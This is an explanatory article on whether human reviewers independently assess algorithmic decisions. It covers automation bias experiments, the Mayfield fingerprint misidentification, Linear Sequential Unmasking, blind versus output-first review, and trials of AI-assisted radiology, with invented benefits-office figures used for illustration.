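# Blind review and tests of whether human reviewers independently assess algorithmic decisions

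## What a human reviewer of an algorithmic decision is supposed to do

In human review of algorithmic decisions, software scores, ranks or recommends, and a person checks the result before it takes effect. Welfare agencies, employers, lenders, hospitals and police forces all use some version of it. The reviewer is supposed to catch the software's mistakes but often does not. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a person to the process does not by itself produce better outcomes.

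At a benefits office, for example, a claimant sends in a form, payslips, bank statements and perhaps a letter from an employer, which make up the case file. Software processes part of the file and either flags the claim for refusal or leaves it unflagged, which amounts to a recommendation to pay. The flag, or its absence, is the output. In other settings, the output might be a risk score, a ranked list of job applicants or a draft decision. A caseworker, the reviewer, receives the file and the output, then confirms, changes or rejects the output. The office writes to the claimant only after this review. The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject.

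The reviewer matters most in cases the software handles badly. The EDPS mentions income records that conflict with what the claimant declared, and undocumented hardship. Suppose a payslip shows a large sum that was two years of back pay, and a letter from the employer explains this. A caseworker who reads the letter can pay the claim, but one who confirms the refusal without opening it is rubber-stamping, which means approving outputs without assessing the case. When the software is right to flag a claim, the office's records look the same whether the caseworker assessed the case or rubber-stamped the refusal.

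### Authority, accuracy and independent assessment

People arguing about human review often fail to distinguish whether the reviewer may change the output, whether the final decisions are right, and whether the reviewer made up their own mind. One of these can be true without the others.

Reviewers can have formal authority to overrule an algorithm but hardly any in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories with different levels of support, and its advisers could formally overrule the result. The EDPS describes advisers with excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to overrule. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Reviewers with real authority may also fail to use it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared tax data with the income that welfare recipients had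 reported, staff had the power to stop a wrong debt notice, but management set targets that rewarded volume, and many employees passed notices through without proper review.

Accuracy is the share of final decisions that the rules and the full facts support. An office with good software can be accurate even if its reviewers do nothing.

A reviewer's assessment is independent if they reach it from the evidence in the case and would have reached it had the output been different. A single decision can't show whether a caseworker who refused a flagged claim would have refused it without the flag, because the caseworker sees each claim with only one output. The office therefore has to run a test. It can plant an error, by giving the reviewer a case with an output known to be wrong, and see whether the reviewer catches it. Or it can randomly assign whether the output opposes or favours an option,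 and measure how much the probability that reviewers pick that option changes when the output goes from opposing it to favouring it. This change is called the flip rate, and it would be zero for fully independent reviewers.

The EDPS borrows four conditions for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues (2024): a means of intervening, the relevant information, the agency to override, and intentions that fit the role. A caseworker could meet all four and still rely on the flag, so the conditions do not guarantee independence in this sense. Data-protection law uses the term "meaningful human involvement" for review that has real influence on a decision, and treats a decision without it as solely automated.

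Some invented figures show how far accuracy and independence can diverge. Suppose the software is right on 95% of claims and the caseworker, judging alone, is right on 90%. Suppose also that their errors are unrelated, so that a claim which defeats the software is no likelier than any other to defeat the caseworker. Multiplying the rates gives four groups of claims:

| | Caseworker alone is right | Caseworker alone is wrong |
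|---|---|---|
| **Software is right** | 85.5% | 9.5% |
| **Software is wrong** | 4.5% | 0.5% |

The office is 95% accurate if the caseworker approves every output and 90% accurate if the caseworker ignores the output. In every 1,000 claims, a caseworker who ignores the output would correct 45 of the software's errors and introduce 95 new ones, so a fully independent reviewer, whose judgment replaces the output, makes the office less accurate. Together they could reach at most 99.5%, if the caseworker followed the output whenever only the software was right and rejected it whenever only the caseworker was right. Following the output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong is called appropriate reliance. But the caseworker is not told which claims are which. The software and the caseworker disagree on 14% of claims, and the software is right in about two-thirds of those disagreements.

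The assumption of unrelated errors is generous. If the software and the caseworker use the same mistyped income record, both will get the claim wrong. In the worst case, the caseworker also gets wrong every claim the software gets wrong, so the 4.5% falls to zero and review corrects no errors.

### The cockpit experiments

The best-known explanation for rubber-stamping is automation bias, an idea that comes from aviation. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* (Kazim and Tomlinson, 2023) quotes the definition that the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka gave in 1996: a habit of relying on automated prompts as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, people rely on the prompt instead of checking for themselves. Mosier and Skitka distinguished two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong prompt, as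 when a caseworker refuses a flagged claim although the file shows that the claimant qualifies. An omission error is missing a problem because there was no prompt, as when a caseworker pays an unflagged claim although the bank statement shows income above the limit.

In a 1992 simulator study, Mosier and two colleagues gave crews a misleading engine-fire scenario. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of the pilots with an automated checklist followed its wrong advice to shut down an engine, while 25% of those with a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

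*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reported another experiment with professional pilots. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), the pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, and the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. Almost all of them shut the engine down, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that they could check five other indicators of a fire. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Pilots who felt accountable for how they handled the automation double-checked more often, but accountability that the experimenters imposed made no significant difference.

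A simulator flight with automation does not show whether pilots would have missed the same events without it. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes an experiment that settled this question for a simplified task. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this half that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six and a wrong prompt for another six.

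Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong prompts, even though instruments they knew to be perfect contradicted the prompts, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Yet they gave more correct responses overall, 88.67 out of 100 compared with 83.68, because the aid helped on the routine events that made up most of the session. An office that measured only accuracy would have judged the aid a success and missed the sharp drop in checking.

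Unquestioning trust in the computer does not explain this well. The students with the aid estimated that its prompting was about 81% reliable, when the true figure was 94%. Skitka then ran scenario studies in which students read what the computer recommended, what the gauges indicated, and how reliable each source was. Given all this information, they mostly went with the more reliable source and showed no general preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had failed to look at the gauges, rather than looked at them and discounted them.

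That conclusion may not apply to every workplace. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people follow the machine without consulting contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know of the evidence and defer anyway. A caseworker shows the weak form if they never open the employer's letter, and the strong form if they read it, find it convincing and still refuse the claim because they assume the software's recommendation must be justified. Putting the letter at the top of the screen might help with the weak form but would do little for the strong form.

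In another of Skitka's experiments, with 144 students, errors did not fall when participants were told they must verify every prompt, when the display showed the word "Verify", or when a second crew member was added. Training that explained commission and omission errors reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omission errors.

It is less certain how far this holds for trained staff doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and the evidence was weaker where experts worked on realistic tasks. Many of the findings of bias came from paid online participants with no stake in the answer. Kazim and Tomlinson also discuss three Dutch experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, with 2,854 participants in all, in which people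 deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts were no more likely to follow a numerical prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. The civil servants in the third experiment, which took place shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, followed the algorithm less. These experiments tested whether people give a number extra weight when it is labelled as coming from an algorithm, but a number can sway a decision whoever produced it.

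### Other pressures towards agreement

Psychologists call that pull anchoring: the tendency of an initial piece of information, even an irrelevant one, to drag later judgments towards it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974. Unlike the weak form of automation bias, it can affect a reviewer who reads the whole file. A common measure is the weight of advice,

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{F - I}{A - I}$$

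where *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate. If a caseworker first puts an overpayment at £200, sees £600 on the screen and settles on £400, the weight is 0.5. This need not be a fault, since moving halfway towards good, independent advice is generally sensible. It becomes one when the advice is wrong and the reviewer had the means to know it.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI estimates influenced 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate in view. The AI estimate counted for nearly as much in the final figure as the expert's own earlier estimate, and it counted for more under a time limit. The experts did better overall with the AI, but wrong advice overturned initially correct judgments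 at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, though it made the resulting errors larger.

The time limit represents the queue that every benefits office has. A caseworker with forty files to clear by the end of the day has minutes for each, and disagreeing with the algorithm usually takes longer than agreeing. Confirming a flag may take one click, while rejecting it means writing out reasons. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such extra work on 2,784 online participants who checked emissions figures labelled as AI output. Some only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to type in the right one. The second group corrected fewer figures and missed more errors. The effect was small, and accuracy did not fall, because this group also made fewer needless corrections.

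Reviewers also have a personal incentive to agree with the software. A caseworker who overrides a flag and pays a claim that later proves fraudulent is personally responsible for the mistake, whereas one who confirms a wrong flag shares the blame with the software. The EDPS lists fear of consequences among the reasons operators don't override outputs. The closest measurements come from research on medical liability. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which members of the public acted as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Over 56% sided against the radiologist when no AI was involved, half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had caught it. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the research, warns in Penn State's *How AI is integrated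 into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists who contradict the AI and turn out to be wrong will have the disagreement held against them. Caseworkers answer to managers and auditors more than to juries, but they face the same kind of incentive.

### When the reviewer sees the output

An office can respond to these pressures by changing whether and when the caseworker sees the flag. In output-first review, the caseworker sees the flag from the start. In decide-first review, the caseworker records a judgment on the claim, then sees the flag and may revise the judgment. In blind review, the caseworker judges the claim without seeing the flag, and the office needs a rule for handling claims where the caseworker's judgment differs from the flag.

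Whether a reviewer examines a case before seeing the algorithm's output can also affect how outsiders judge the review. The Penn State account describes a second mock-jury experiment, with 282 participants, about a radiologist who wrongly contradicted the AI. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when they read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when they read it both before and after seeing the flag. The jurors were judging the radiologist's care, so their answers are not evidence that reading the scan twice was more accurate.

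Identity blinding hides details such as name or race from the reviewer, whether or not the algorithm's output is shown. It can be confused with blind review, which hides the output. In one of the Dutch experiments that Kazim and Tomlinson discuss, participants relied more on a low score when the teacher had a traditionally Moroccan name. Identity blinding would have hidden the name but not the score, and blind review would have done the reverse.

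Some researchers and practitioners think reviewers should commit to a judgment before they see the algorithm's output, since nobody can reliably set aside an answer they have already read. Others would show the output from the start and measure how well reviewers use it, because withholding good advice makes decisions less accurate, and the people affected need correct decisions. A third view is that case-by-case review cannot be the safeguard with either approach, and that protection has to come from testing the algorithm and deciding whether to use it at all.

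## The case for having reviewers decide before they see the algorithm's answer

If a caseworker records a judgment on a claim before seeing the algorithm's flag, the flag cannot have influenced it. Once the caseworker has seen the flag, nobody can work out what they would have decided without it, even if a manager tells them to disregard it. The office can then only estimate the flag's influence, and only across many claims.

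The best-known advocate of this view is Itiel Dror, a cognitive scientist who studies forensic experts. In *Biased and Biasing*, Dror (2025) argues that cognitive bias affects honest and competent people, that experience does not protect them from it, that willpower cannot remove it, and that trying to suppress it can even strengthen it. This fits Skitka's simulator experiments, where telling students to verify every prompt did not reduce their errors. An office that can't rely on reviewers' effort or awareness can still control the order in which they receive information.

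### The Mayfield fingerprint

Decide-first procedures owe much to a famous mistake in forensic science. After the 2004 Madrid train bombings, Spanish police sent the FBI images of a fingerprint that, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Says Mistaken Arrest Was Due to FBI’s Sloppy Work* (2006), came from a bag of detonators. An FBI examiner ran an automated search of a huge fingerprint database, which returned a list of similar prints. The examiner concluded that one of them, from Oregon lawyer Brandon Mayfield, was a match. Two colleagues agreed, and the FBI arrested Mayfield, but the print belonged to someone else.

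*Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, describes how the examiner misidentified the print. Before the computer search, the examiner had marked seven features, four where a ridge ended and three where a ridge split in two. After seeing Mayfield's print, the examiner reinterpreted five of the seven, each time bringing the crime-scene print closer to Mayfield's. A later comparison with the true source showed that four of those five features had been marked correctly the first time. The examiner also charted 15 points of agreement with Mayfield's print, five of which matched nothing on the true source's finger. The Inspector General called this circular reasoning, in which the examiner read features of Mayfield's print back into the blurred one.

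The seven marks survive only because the search required them. FBI rules did not require a record of the first analysis, and the examiner told investigators that when he compared prints, he ignored how he had coded them for the search. With a full record, a supervisor could have asked why five readings had changed.

The second examiner knew that a colleague had already declared a match. The unit chief knew this too, and he admitted that respect for both colleagues had biased his own review. The unit had completed thousands of identifications in his roughly three years as chief, and he had never had to resolve a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier. A panel of seven fingerprint experts recommended blind verification, in which the second examiner does not know the first one's conclusion. According to the Office of the Inspector General, the FBI Laboratory began reviewing earlier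 identifications, including those of prisoners facing execution.

Blind verification might not have prevented this error. The Inspector General did not find enough evidence that the verification procedure had caused it, and a court-appointed outside expert also matched the print to Mayfield. That expert was not blind either, and later described the moment when "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". But the two men's fingerprints were unusually alike, with as many as ten features in similar positions. The search is built to find the closest prints in the database, so its wrong candidates are the ones most likely to mislead an examiner. The software and the reviewer therefore tend to err on the same prints, and a second examiner who works blind may make the same mistake.

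### Moving the match up and down the list

In *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) tested how often a computer's ranking sways examiners doing their normal jobs, which the Mayfield case can't show. The full details are in Dror and Wertheim's (2011) report to the Justice Department, *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*.

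The researchers added 160 crime-scene prints of medium or low quality to the routine work of 23 qualified examiners, who did not know they were in a study. Each print came with a list of 10 or 20 candidates. Most lists contained no true match. In the rest, the researchers put the match at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom. The examiners had to reach a conclusion on every candidate, for a total of 55,200 comparisons.

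Examiners missed 27% of the true matches, either by ruling them out or by calling them inconclusive. The rate was 26% for matches at the top of the list, 28% near the top, 31% near the bottom and 26% at the bottom. These differences were small enough to be due to chance, so position had no overall effect on misses. But examiners spent longer on a matching print when it was first on the list than when the same print appeared lower down. They made more errors in quick comparisons, and the increase was larger when the match was below first place. Because examiners chose their own pace, the experiment can't show that hurrying caused the errors.

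There were only 49 false matches, and they clustered around the first two places on the list. In 37 of them, the examiner had reported more than one match on the same list, possibly by misclicking. The other 12 still clustered near the top. Examiners may have trusted the top of the list too much, but the computer also puts the most similar prints there, so one would expect more false matches there anyway. Dror and Wertheim reply that some false matches occurred when the true match was further down the same list. There were only a few of these, and the four on the longer lists were all possible misclicks. That leaves too few cases to tell the two explanations apart.

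In two follow-up experiments, the researchers changed the scores that the computer showed beside each candidate, which had no significant overall effect on how often examiners missed matches. They also shuffled some lists so that rank and score no longer tracked resemblance. Examiners missed more matches on these lists in one experiment but not in the other.

The software could easily hide the ranking by presenting the candidates in random order. Dror and Wertheim declined to recommend this because they first wanted to know whether the ranking helps examiners more than it biases them.

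### Face matching with a verdict attached

Fingerprint examiners need to see the candidate print to do their job, but they don't need its rank or score. A verdict such as "same person" is closer to the flag on a benefits claim. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, using a seven-point scale of certainty. Some volunteers saw no verdict. Others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people". The researchers attributed the labels to a computer for one group and to a human for another. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the other half.

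The results cover 12 difficult pairs and the 343 volunteers who passed a simple check with celebrity faces:

| Label shown | Non-matching pairs judged "same" | Matching pairs judged "same" | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 75% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 75% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 73% |

Switching the label from "different people" to "same person" made volunteers more likely to answer "same person", by 8 percentage points for non-matching pairs and 6 points for matching pairs. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, because the "same person" label produced more correct matches as well as more false ones. More volunteers said they distrusted other people's identifications than a computer's, but the two sources swayed them equally.

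Howard and colleagues then asked whether the labels had distracted people from the faces. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they give one of the answers. If *H* is the share of matching pairs judged "same", *F* is the share of non-matching pairs judged "same", and *z* converts a share into its position on a standard normal curve, the two measures are

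$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

The first measure, sensitivity, would fall if people paid less attention to the faces. It was 1.39 with no label, 1.38 with the label "different people" and 1.24 with "same person", and the differences were within the margin of error. The second, the criterion, measures how alike two faces must look before someone answers "same". It was clearly lower with "same person" (0.05) than with "different people" (0.27). The volunteers could tell the faces apart about as well with a label as without one, but they needed less resemblance to answer "same" when the label was "same person".

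People in Skitka's simulator failed to look at the gauges, which a manager could fix, at least in principle, by making them look. That wouldn't help these volunteers, who examined the evidence and still shifted their standard. The obvious remedy for them is to withhold the label. The effect was modest, though. The volunteers were members of the public filling in a paper booklet, and most of their answers would have been the same with either label.

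Later research supports this conclusion. According to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Barragan and colleagues replicated the result and found a stronger effect when face coverings made the comparison harder. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* reports that participants thought a candidate looked more like the culprit when the software had supposedly given that candidate a higher similarity score, although the scores were random. The most direct evidence that people can't set a verdict aside is an earlier experiment, described in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, in which participants followed an algorithm's labels even when told to ignore them.

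### Linear Sequential Unmasking

Forensic scientists have turned the argument into a working procedure. Dror and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, proposed Linear Sequential Unmasking (LSU), which for a fingerprint works like this:

1. The examiner studies the crime-scene print alone and records its features.
2. The examiner then sees the print of the suspect or candidate and compares the two.
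3. The examiner may revise the first analysis, but only within limits, and must document every change.

Limiting the changes examiners can make to their analysis matters as much as the order in which they see the prints. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* quotes the original description of the method, which calls for a "balanced restriction on the changes that are permitted" after the examiner has seen the second print. Under this rule, the FBI examiner could still have reinterpreted five of the seven features, but the verifier would have had a record of the changes and could have questioned them.

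Seeing another print can affect even an examiner's decision about whether a crime-scene fingerprint is clear enough to use. In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim found that examiners were more inclined to call a print suitable for comparison when they saw it next to a print from a different finger than when they saw it alone.

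LSU suits work that compares two patterns. Dror and Jeff Kukucka later expanded it into LSU-E, which can cover any forensic field. Under LSU-E, examiners first see the information that is least biasing, most relevant to the task and most objective, meaning that it leaves the least room for interpretation. A pathologist, for example, would examine the body before reading about the circumstances of the death. Examiners should not see irrelevant information, such as a suspect's criminal record in a fingerprint case.

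Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, turned this into a worksheet with ratings from 1 to 5. High numbers are reasons to delay or withhold the information:

| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the crime scene | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Rankings from a fingerprint search | 4 | 4 | 3 |
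| Another examiner's conclusion | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| A suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The computer's ranking gets only a moderate score for irrelevance, because a good ranking contains information about the case. That is a reason to show it late rather than withhold it entirely. By the same reasoning, a reviewer in a benefits office would see the payslips, bank statements and employer's letter first and the algorithm's flag last.

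LSU-E is also meant to make experts more consistent. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint experts who examined the same prints twice changed their conclusions 10% of the time. So some of the answers that reviewers change after seeing an algorithm's output would have changed on a second look anyway.

Stephens and Neal (2026), in *A Digital Linear Sequential Unmasking-Expanded Toolkit for Information Management In Forensic Psychology*, planned to have about 600 licensed mental-health evaluators use a digital version of the procedure on mock cases. They wanted to study which information the evaluators prioritise and how usable the toolkit is. They did not plan to test whether it makes evaluations more accurate.

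### Arranging it in an office

In the most thorough arrangement, the software processes the claim and stores its answer where the caseworker can't see it. The caseworker then reads the file and records a decision. The office sends the letter if the two answers match. Otherwise, a senior caseworker receives the file with both answers and settles the disagreement, preferably without knowing which answer came from the software. Howard and colleagues suggest something similar for face examiners, who would decide without seeing the algorithm's answer before a third party combined the two.

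The invented figures from the previous section, with software that is right on 95% of claims and a caseworker who is right on 90%, give an idea of what this would achieve. The two would disagree on 140 of every 1,000 claims. In another 5, both would be wrong, and the office would send the wrong letter without anyone noticing. If the senior caseworker settles a share *q* of the disagreements correctly, the office's accuracy is

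$$85.5\% + 14\% \times q$$

At *q* = 80%, accuracy is 96.7%, which is better than the software alone. But there is a gain only if the senior caseworker does better on the hard cases than they would by always siding with the software, which would make *q* 68%.

Decide-first review needs only one caseworker:

1. The caseworker opens the file with the flag hidden.
2. The caseworker records a decision and the main reasons for it.
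3. The system adds the time and locks the entry.
4. The flag appears.
5. The caseworker keeps or changes the decision in a new entry, and the first one stays on record.

Only the first entry is independent, because the final decision may still follow the flag. But the office can now see how often caseworkers changed their minds and in which direction. The timestamp shows the order of events but not the quality of the first judgment, since a caseworker who knows the flag is coming can enter a quick guess and wait for it.

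In blind verification, the first caseworker sees the algorithm's flag while deciding the claim, and a second caseworker then judges the claim without seeing the flag or the first decision. Quigley-McBride and colleagues argue that a verifier who knows a colleague's conclusion tends to agree with it, so the agreement adds no independent support.

All of these arrangements fail if the reviewer can guess the output. If only flagged claims go to a caseworker, the caseworker knows that each one was flagged. If a laboratory only sends declared matches for verification, the verifier knows what the first examiner concluded. To prevent this, the office or laboratory has to mix in other cases, which adds work.

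### The cost of judging blind

Suppose an office handles 1,000 claims a week and each takes 15 minutes to read properly. Reading every claim once takes 250 hours, and having a second person read them takes another 250. If reviewers decide before they see the algorithm's answer, the office doesn't need a second reader, but someone still has to read every file in full, which many offices bought the software to avoid.

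The usual answer is to blind only a random sample. A second reading of 5% of claims would add 12.5 hours a week. The office could also avoid the second reading by hiding the flag in a random sample of ordinary reviews and comparing the results with reviews where caseworkers saw it. Suppose caseworkers refuse 95% of flagged claims when they see the flag and 70% when they don't. Seeing the flag then raises refusals by 25 percentage points, though this doesn't show how many of the extra refusals are mistakes. With 400 flagged claims in the hidden sample, the margin of error on the 70% would be about 4.5 points either way.

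The screen has to show a notice that the flag is hidden. Otherwise, caseworkers will take a missing flag as a recommendation to pay. But caseworkers who see the notice will also know they are being tested, and may read those files more carefully than usual. Dror and Wertheim avoided this problem because their examiners thought every list was ordinary work.

An office that wants to know how much its caseworkers rely on the flag can avoid the cost of blind review in every case by using it in only a sample. This does little for claimants outside the sample, whose caseworkers still see the flag first. The office could reserve full blind review for decisions that do the most harm when wrong, much as the fingerprint panel recommended second verifications for designated cases.

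### Defending the first answer

A recorded judgment may also be hard to give up. A caseworker who has written "refuse" and then sees that the software found no problem might look for reasons to defend the refusal. The FBI Laboratory behaved this way in the Mayfield case. In April 2004, Spanish police reported that their examination had not confirmed the match. Two days later, laboratory staff told colleagues that they were "absolutely confident" in it, without finding out why the Spanish examiners disagreed. The unit chief flew to Madrid the following week to explain the FBI's position.

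People don't always cling to a first answer. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* recorded their own estimates two weeks before they saw the AI's, and they still moved about halfway towards the AI's. But they could have forgotten their estimates in two weeks, whereas a caseworker in decide-first review would see the algorithm's flag moments after deciding. Experiments that compare decide-first with output-first review can measure how often people keep a wrong first answer in that situation.

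The design of the form can make the problem better or worse. *Bias in the Loop* found that people corrected fewer errors when a correction took more work. If caseworkers have to write a justification only when they change their first answer, many will keep that answer. The office could ask for a reason whenever the first answer and the flag disagree, whichever one the caseworker chooses. It should also let caseworkers revise their first answers, because first readings can be wrong. The FBI examiner reinterpreted five features after seeing Mayfield's print, and one of those changes was correct.

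The Inspector General suggested sending a disputed print to a new examiner who had not committed to a conclusion. In a benefits office, that would mean giving the claim to another caseworker whenever the first caseworker's judgment differs from the algorithm's flag. With the invented figures above, this would add 140 readings for every 1,000 claims.

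## The case for showing the output and measuring how well reviewers use it

Sending every disagreement to a second caseworker is expensive, and supporters of output-first review doubt that the independence it protects justifies the expense. They value independence only as a means to good decisions, because a claimant whose rent depends on a payment needs the right decision and gains little from knowing that the caseworker reached it unaided. If the software is right on 95% of claims, its flag is one of the most informative items in the file, and a caseworker who can't see it has less evidence than the office does.

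Probability theory supports this argument up to a point. Someone who knows how reliable a piece of information is, and how much it overlaps with what they already know, can't expect to decide worse after receiving it, because they can always give it no weight. Real reviewers often don't know either of these things. Supporters of this view would therefore show the output and measure what reviewers do with it. The standard they use is appropriate reliance:

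| | Reviewer follows the output | Reviewer rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Appropriate | Underreliance: a needless correction |
| **Output is wrong** | Overreliance: a missed error | Appropriate |

A reviewer can meet this standard without being independent. A caseworker who is torn about a claim and follows the flag may be relying on it appropriately, but would have decided the other way if the flag had been different.

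### Telling the disagreements apart

In the invented benefits office, the software is right in 95 of the 140 disagreements in every 1,000 claims, and the caseworker in 45. Settling each one by tossing a coin would lower accuracy from the software's 95% to 92.5%. If the caseworker follows the software in a share *s* of the 95 disagreements where it is right, and rejects it in a share *r* of the 45 where it is wrong, then

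$$\text{accuracy} = 85.5\% + 9.5\% \times s + 4.5\% \times r$$

This is above 95% only if the caseworker corrects more errors than they introduce. A caseworker who corrects 30 of the 45 errors loses the whole benefit by wrongly changing 30 of the other 95 claims.

So review adds value only if the caseworker can tell which disagreements the software got wrong. Disagreeing with the software is not reason enough to overrule it, since the software is right in about two-thirds of disagreements. The caseworker needs evidence that is much more common when the software is wrong. Suppose a document such as the employer's letter about back pay supports the caseworker in 18 of the 45 disagreements where the software is wrong, but in only 5 of the 95 where it is right. A caseworker who overrules the software only when there is such a document brings the office's accuracy to 96.3%, without a second reader.

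These figures still assume, optimistically, that the caseworker and the software make unrelated errors. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) tested 69 physicians and found that they were less accurate on the cases the AI got wrong, even when they saw no AI prediction. Suppose the caseworker is still right on 90% of all claims but on only 60% of those the software gets wrong. Then the caseworker is right on 30 of the software's errors instead of 45, the software is right in 73% of the disagreements, and choosing correctly in every disagreement would make the office 98% accurate instead of 99.5%.

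### Mammograms with the AI's marks on them

The best evidence that people can do well when they can see an algorithm's output comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial, according to Lund University, AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious findings for them.

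ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises earlier analyses, which found that the new arrangement cut radiologists' reading workload by 44% and detected 29% more cancers. But some of the extra cancers may be slow-growing tumours that would never have caused harm. A better test is how many cancers the screening missed. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

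The trial had randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two arrangements. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard double reading. The difference, about 82 women against 93, could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that the AI arrangement was not meaningfully worse, and it did. False alarms did not increase. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear, according to the medical reference service epocrates.

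According to the same source, standard screening caught 73.8% of cancers. This and the other figures imply that radiologists found about 5 cancers per 1,000 women without AI and 6.4 with it, which would raise the share caught to about 80%. They also imply that the AI group had roughly 1.2 more cancers per 1,000 women in total, although random assignment should have made the groups alike. The extra cancers are probably a mix of tumours that would have come to light after the follow-up ended and tumours that never would have.

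For a benefits office, the trial shows that a process with a visible output can match or beat two people working without one, and save a lot of labour. It can't show how much the radiologists' use of the marks contributed, because no group read the mammograms with the marks hidden. The AI group also differed from the standard group in how many people looked at each image, which depended on the AI's score. Output can also be shown later, as in the German PRAIM study, where some of the AI's warnings appeared only after the radiologist had judged the scan.

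### Radiologists who saw good advice and did no better

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, isolated the effect that MASAI could not. They had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays of past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, but the researchers separately varied whether they also saw the patient's clinical history and whether they saw the AI's estimate of how likely each condition was. Some radiologists read the same patients under all four combinations, with at least two weeks between readings. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists, who did not see the AI's estimates.

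The AI used only the X-ray, yet it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimate moved the radiologists' own estimates 18% closer to it, but did not make them more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' standard. The best possible combination of the radiologists and the AI would have outperformed 86% of the radiologists.

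The gains and losses from using the AI cancelled out in the average. Radiologists did better with the AI when it predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. The AI also helped radiologists who were undecided, and hurt those who had been confident that the patient did not have the condition.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how the radiologists revised their beliefs. In simplified form,

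$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \cdot \log(\text{strength of AI evidence}) + d \cdot \log(\text{odds from own reading})$$

The strength of the AI evidence is how many times more likely the AI's estimate would be if the patient had the condition than if they did not. An ideal reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1 and counts only what the AI adds to what they have already seen. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading (*b* < *d*), which the researchers call automation neglect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI advice, found the same pattern. The radiologists also treated the AI's estimate as separate evidence, although both readings came from the same X-ray.

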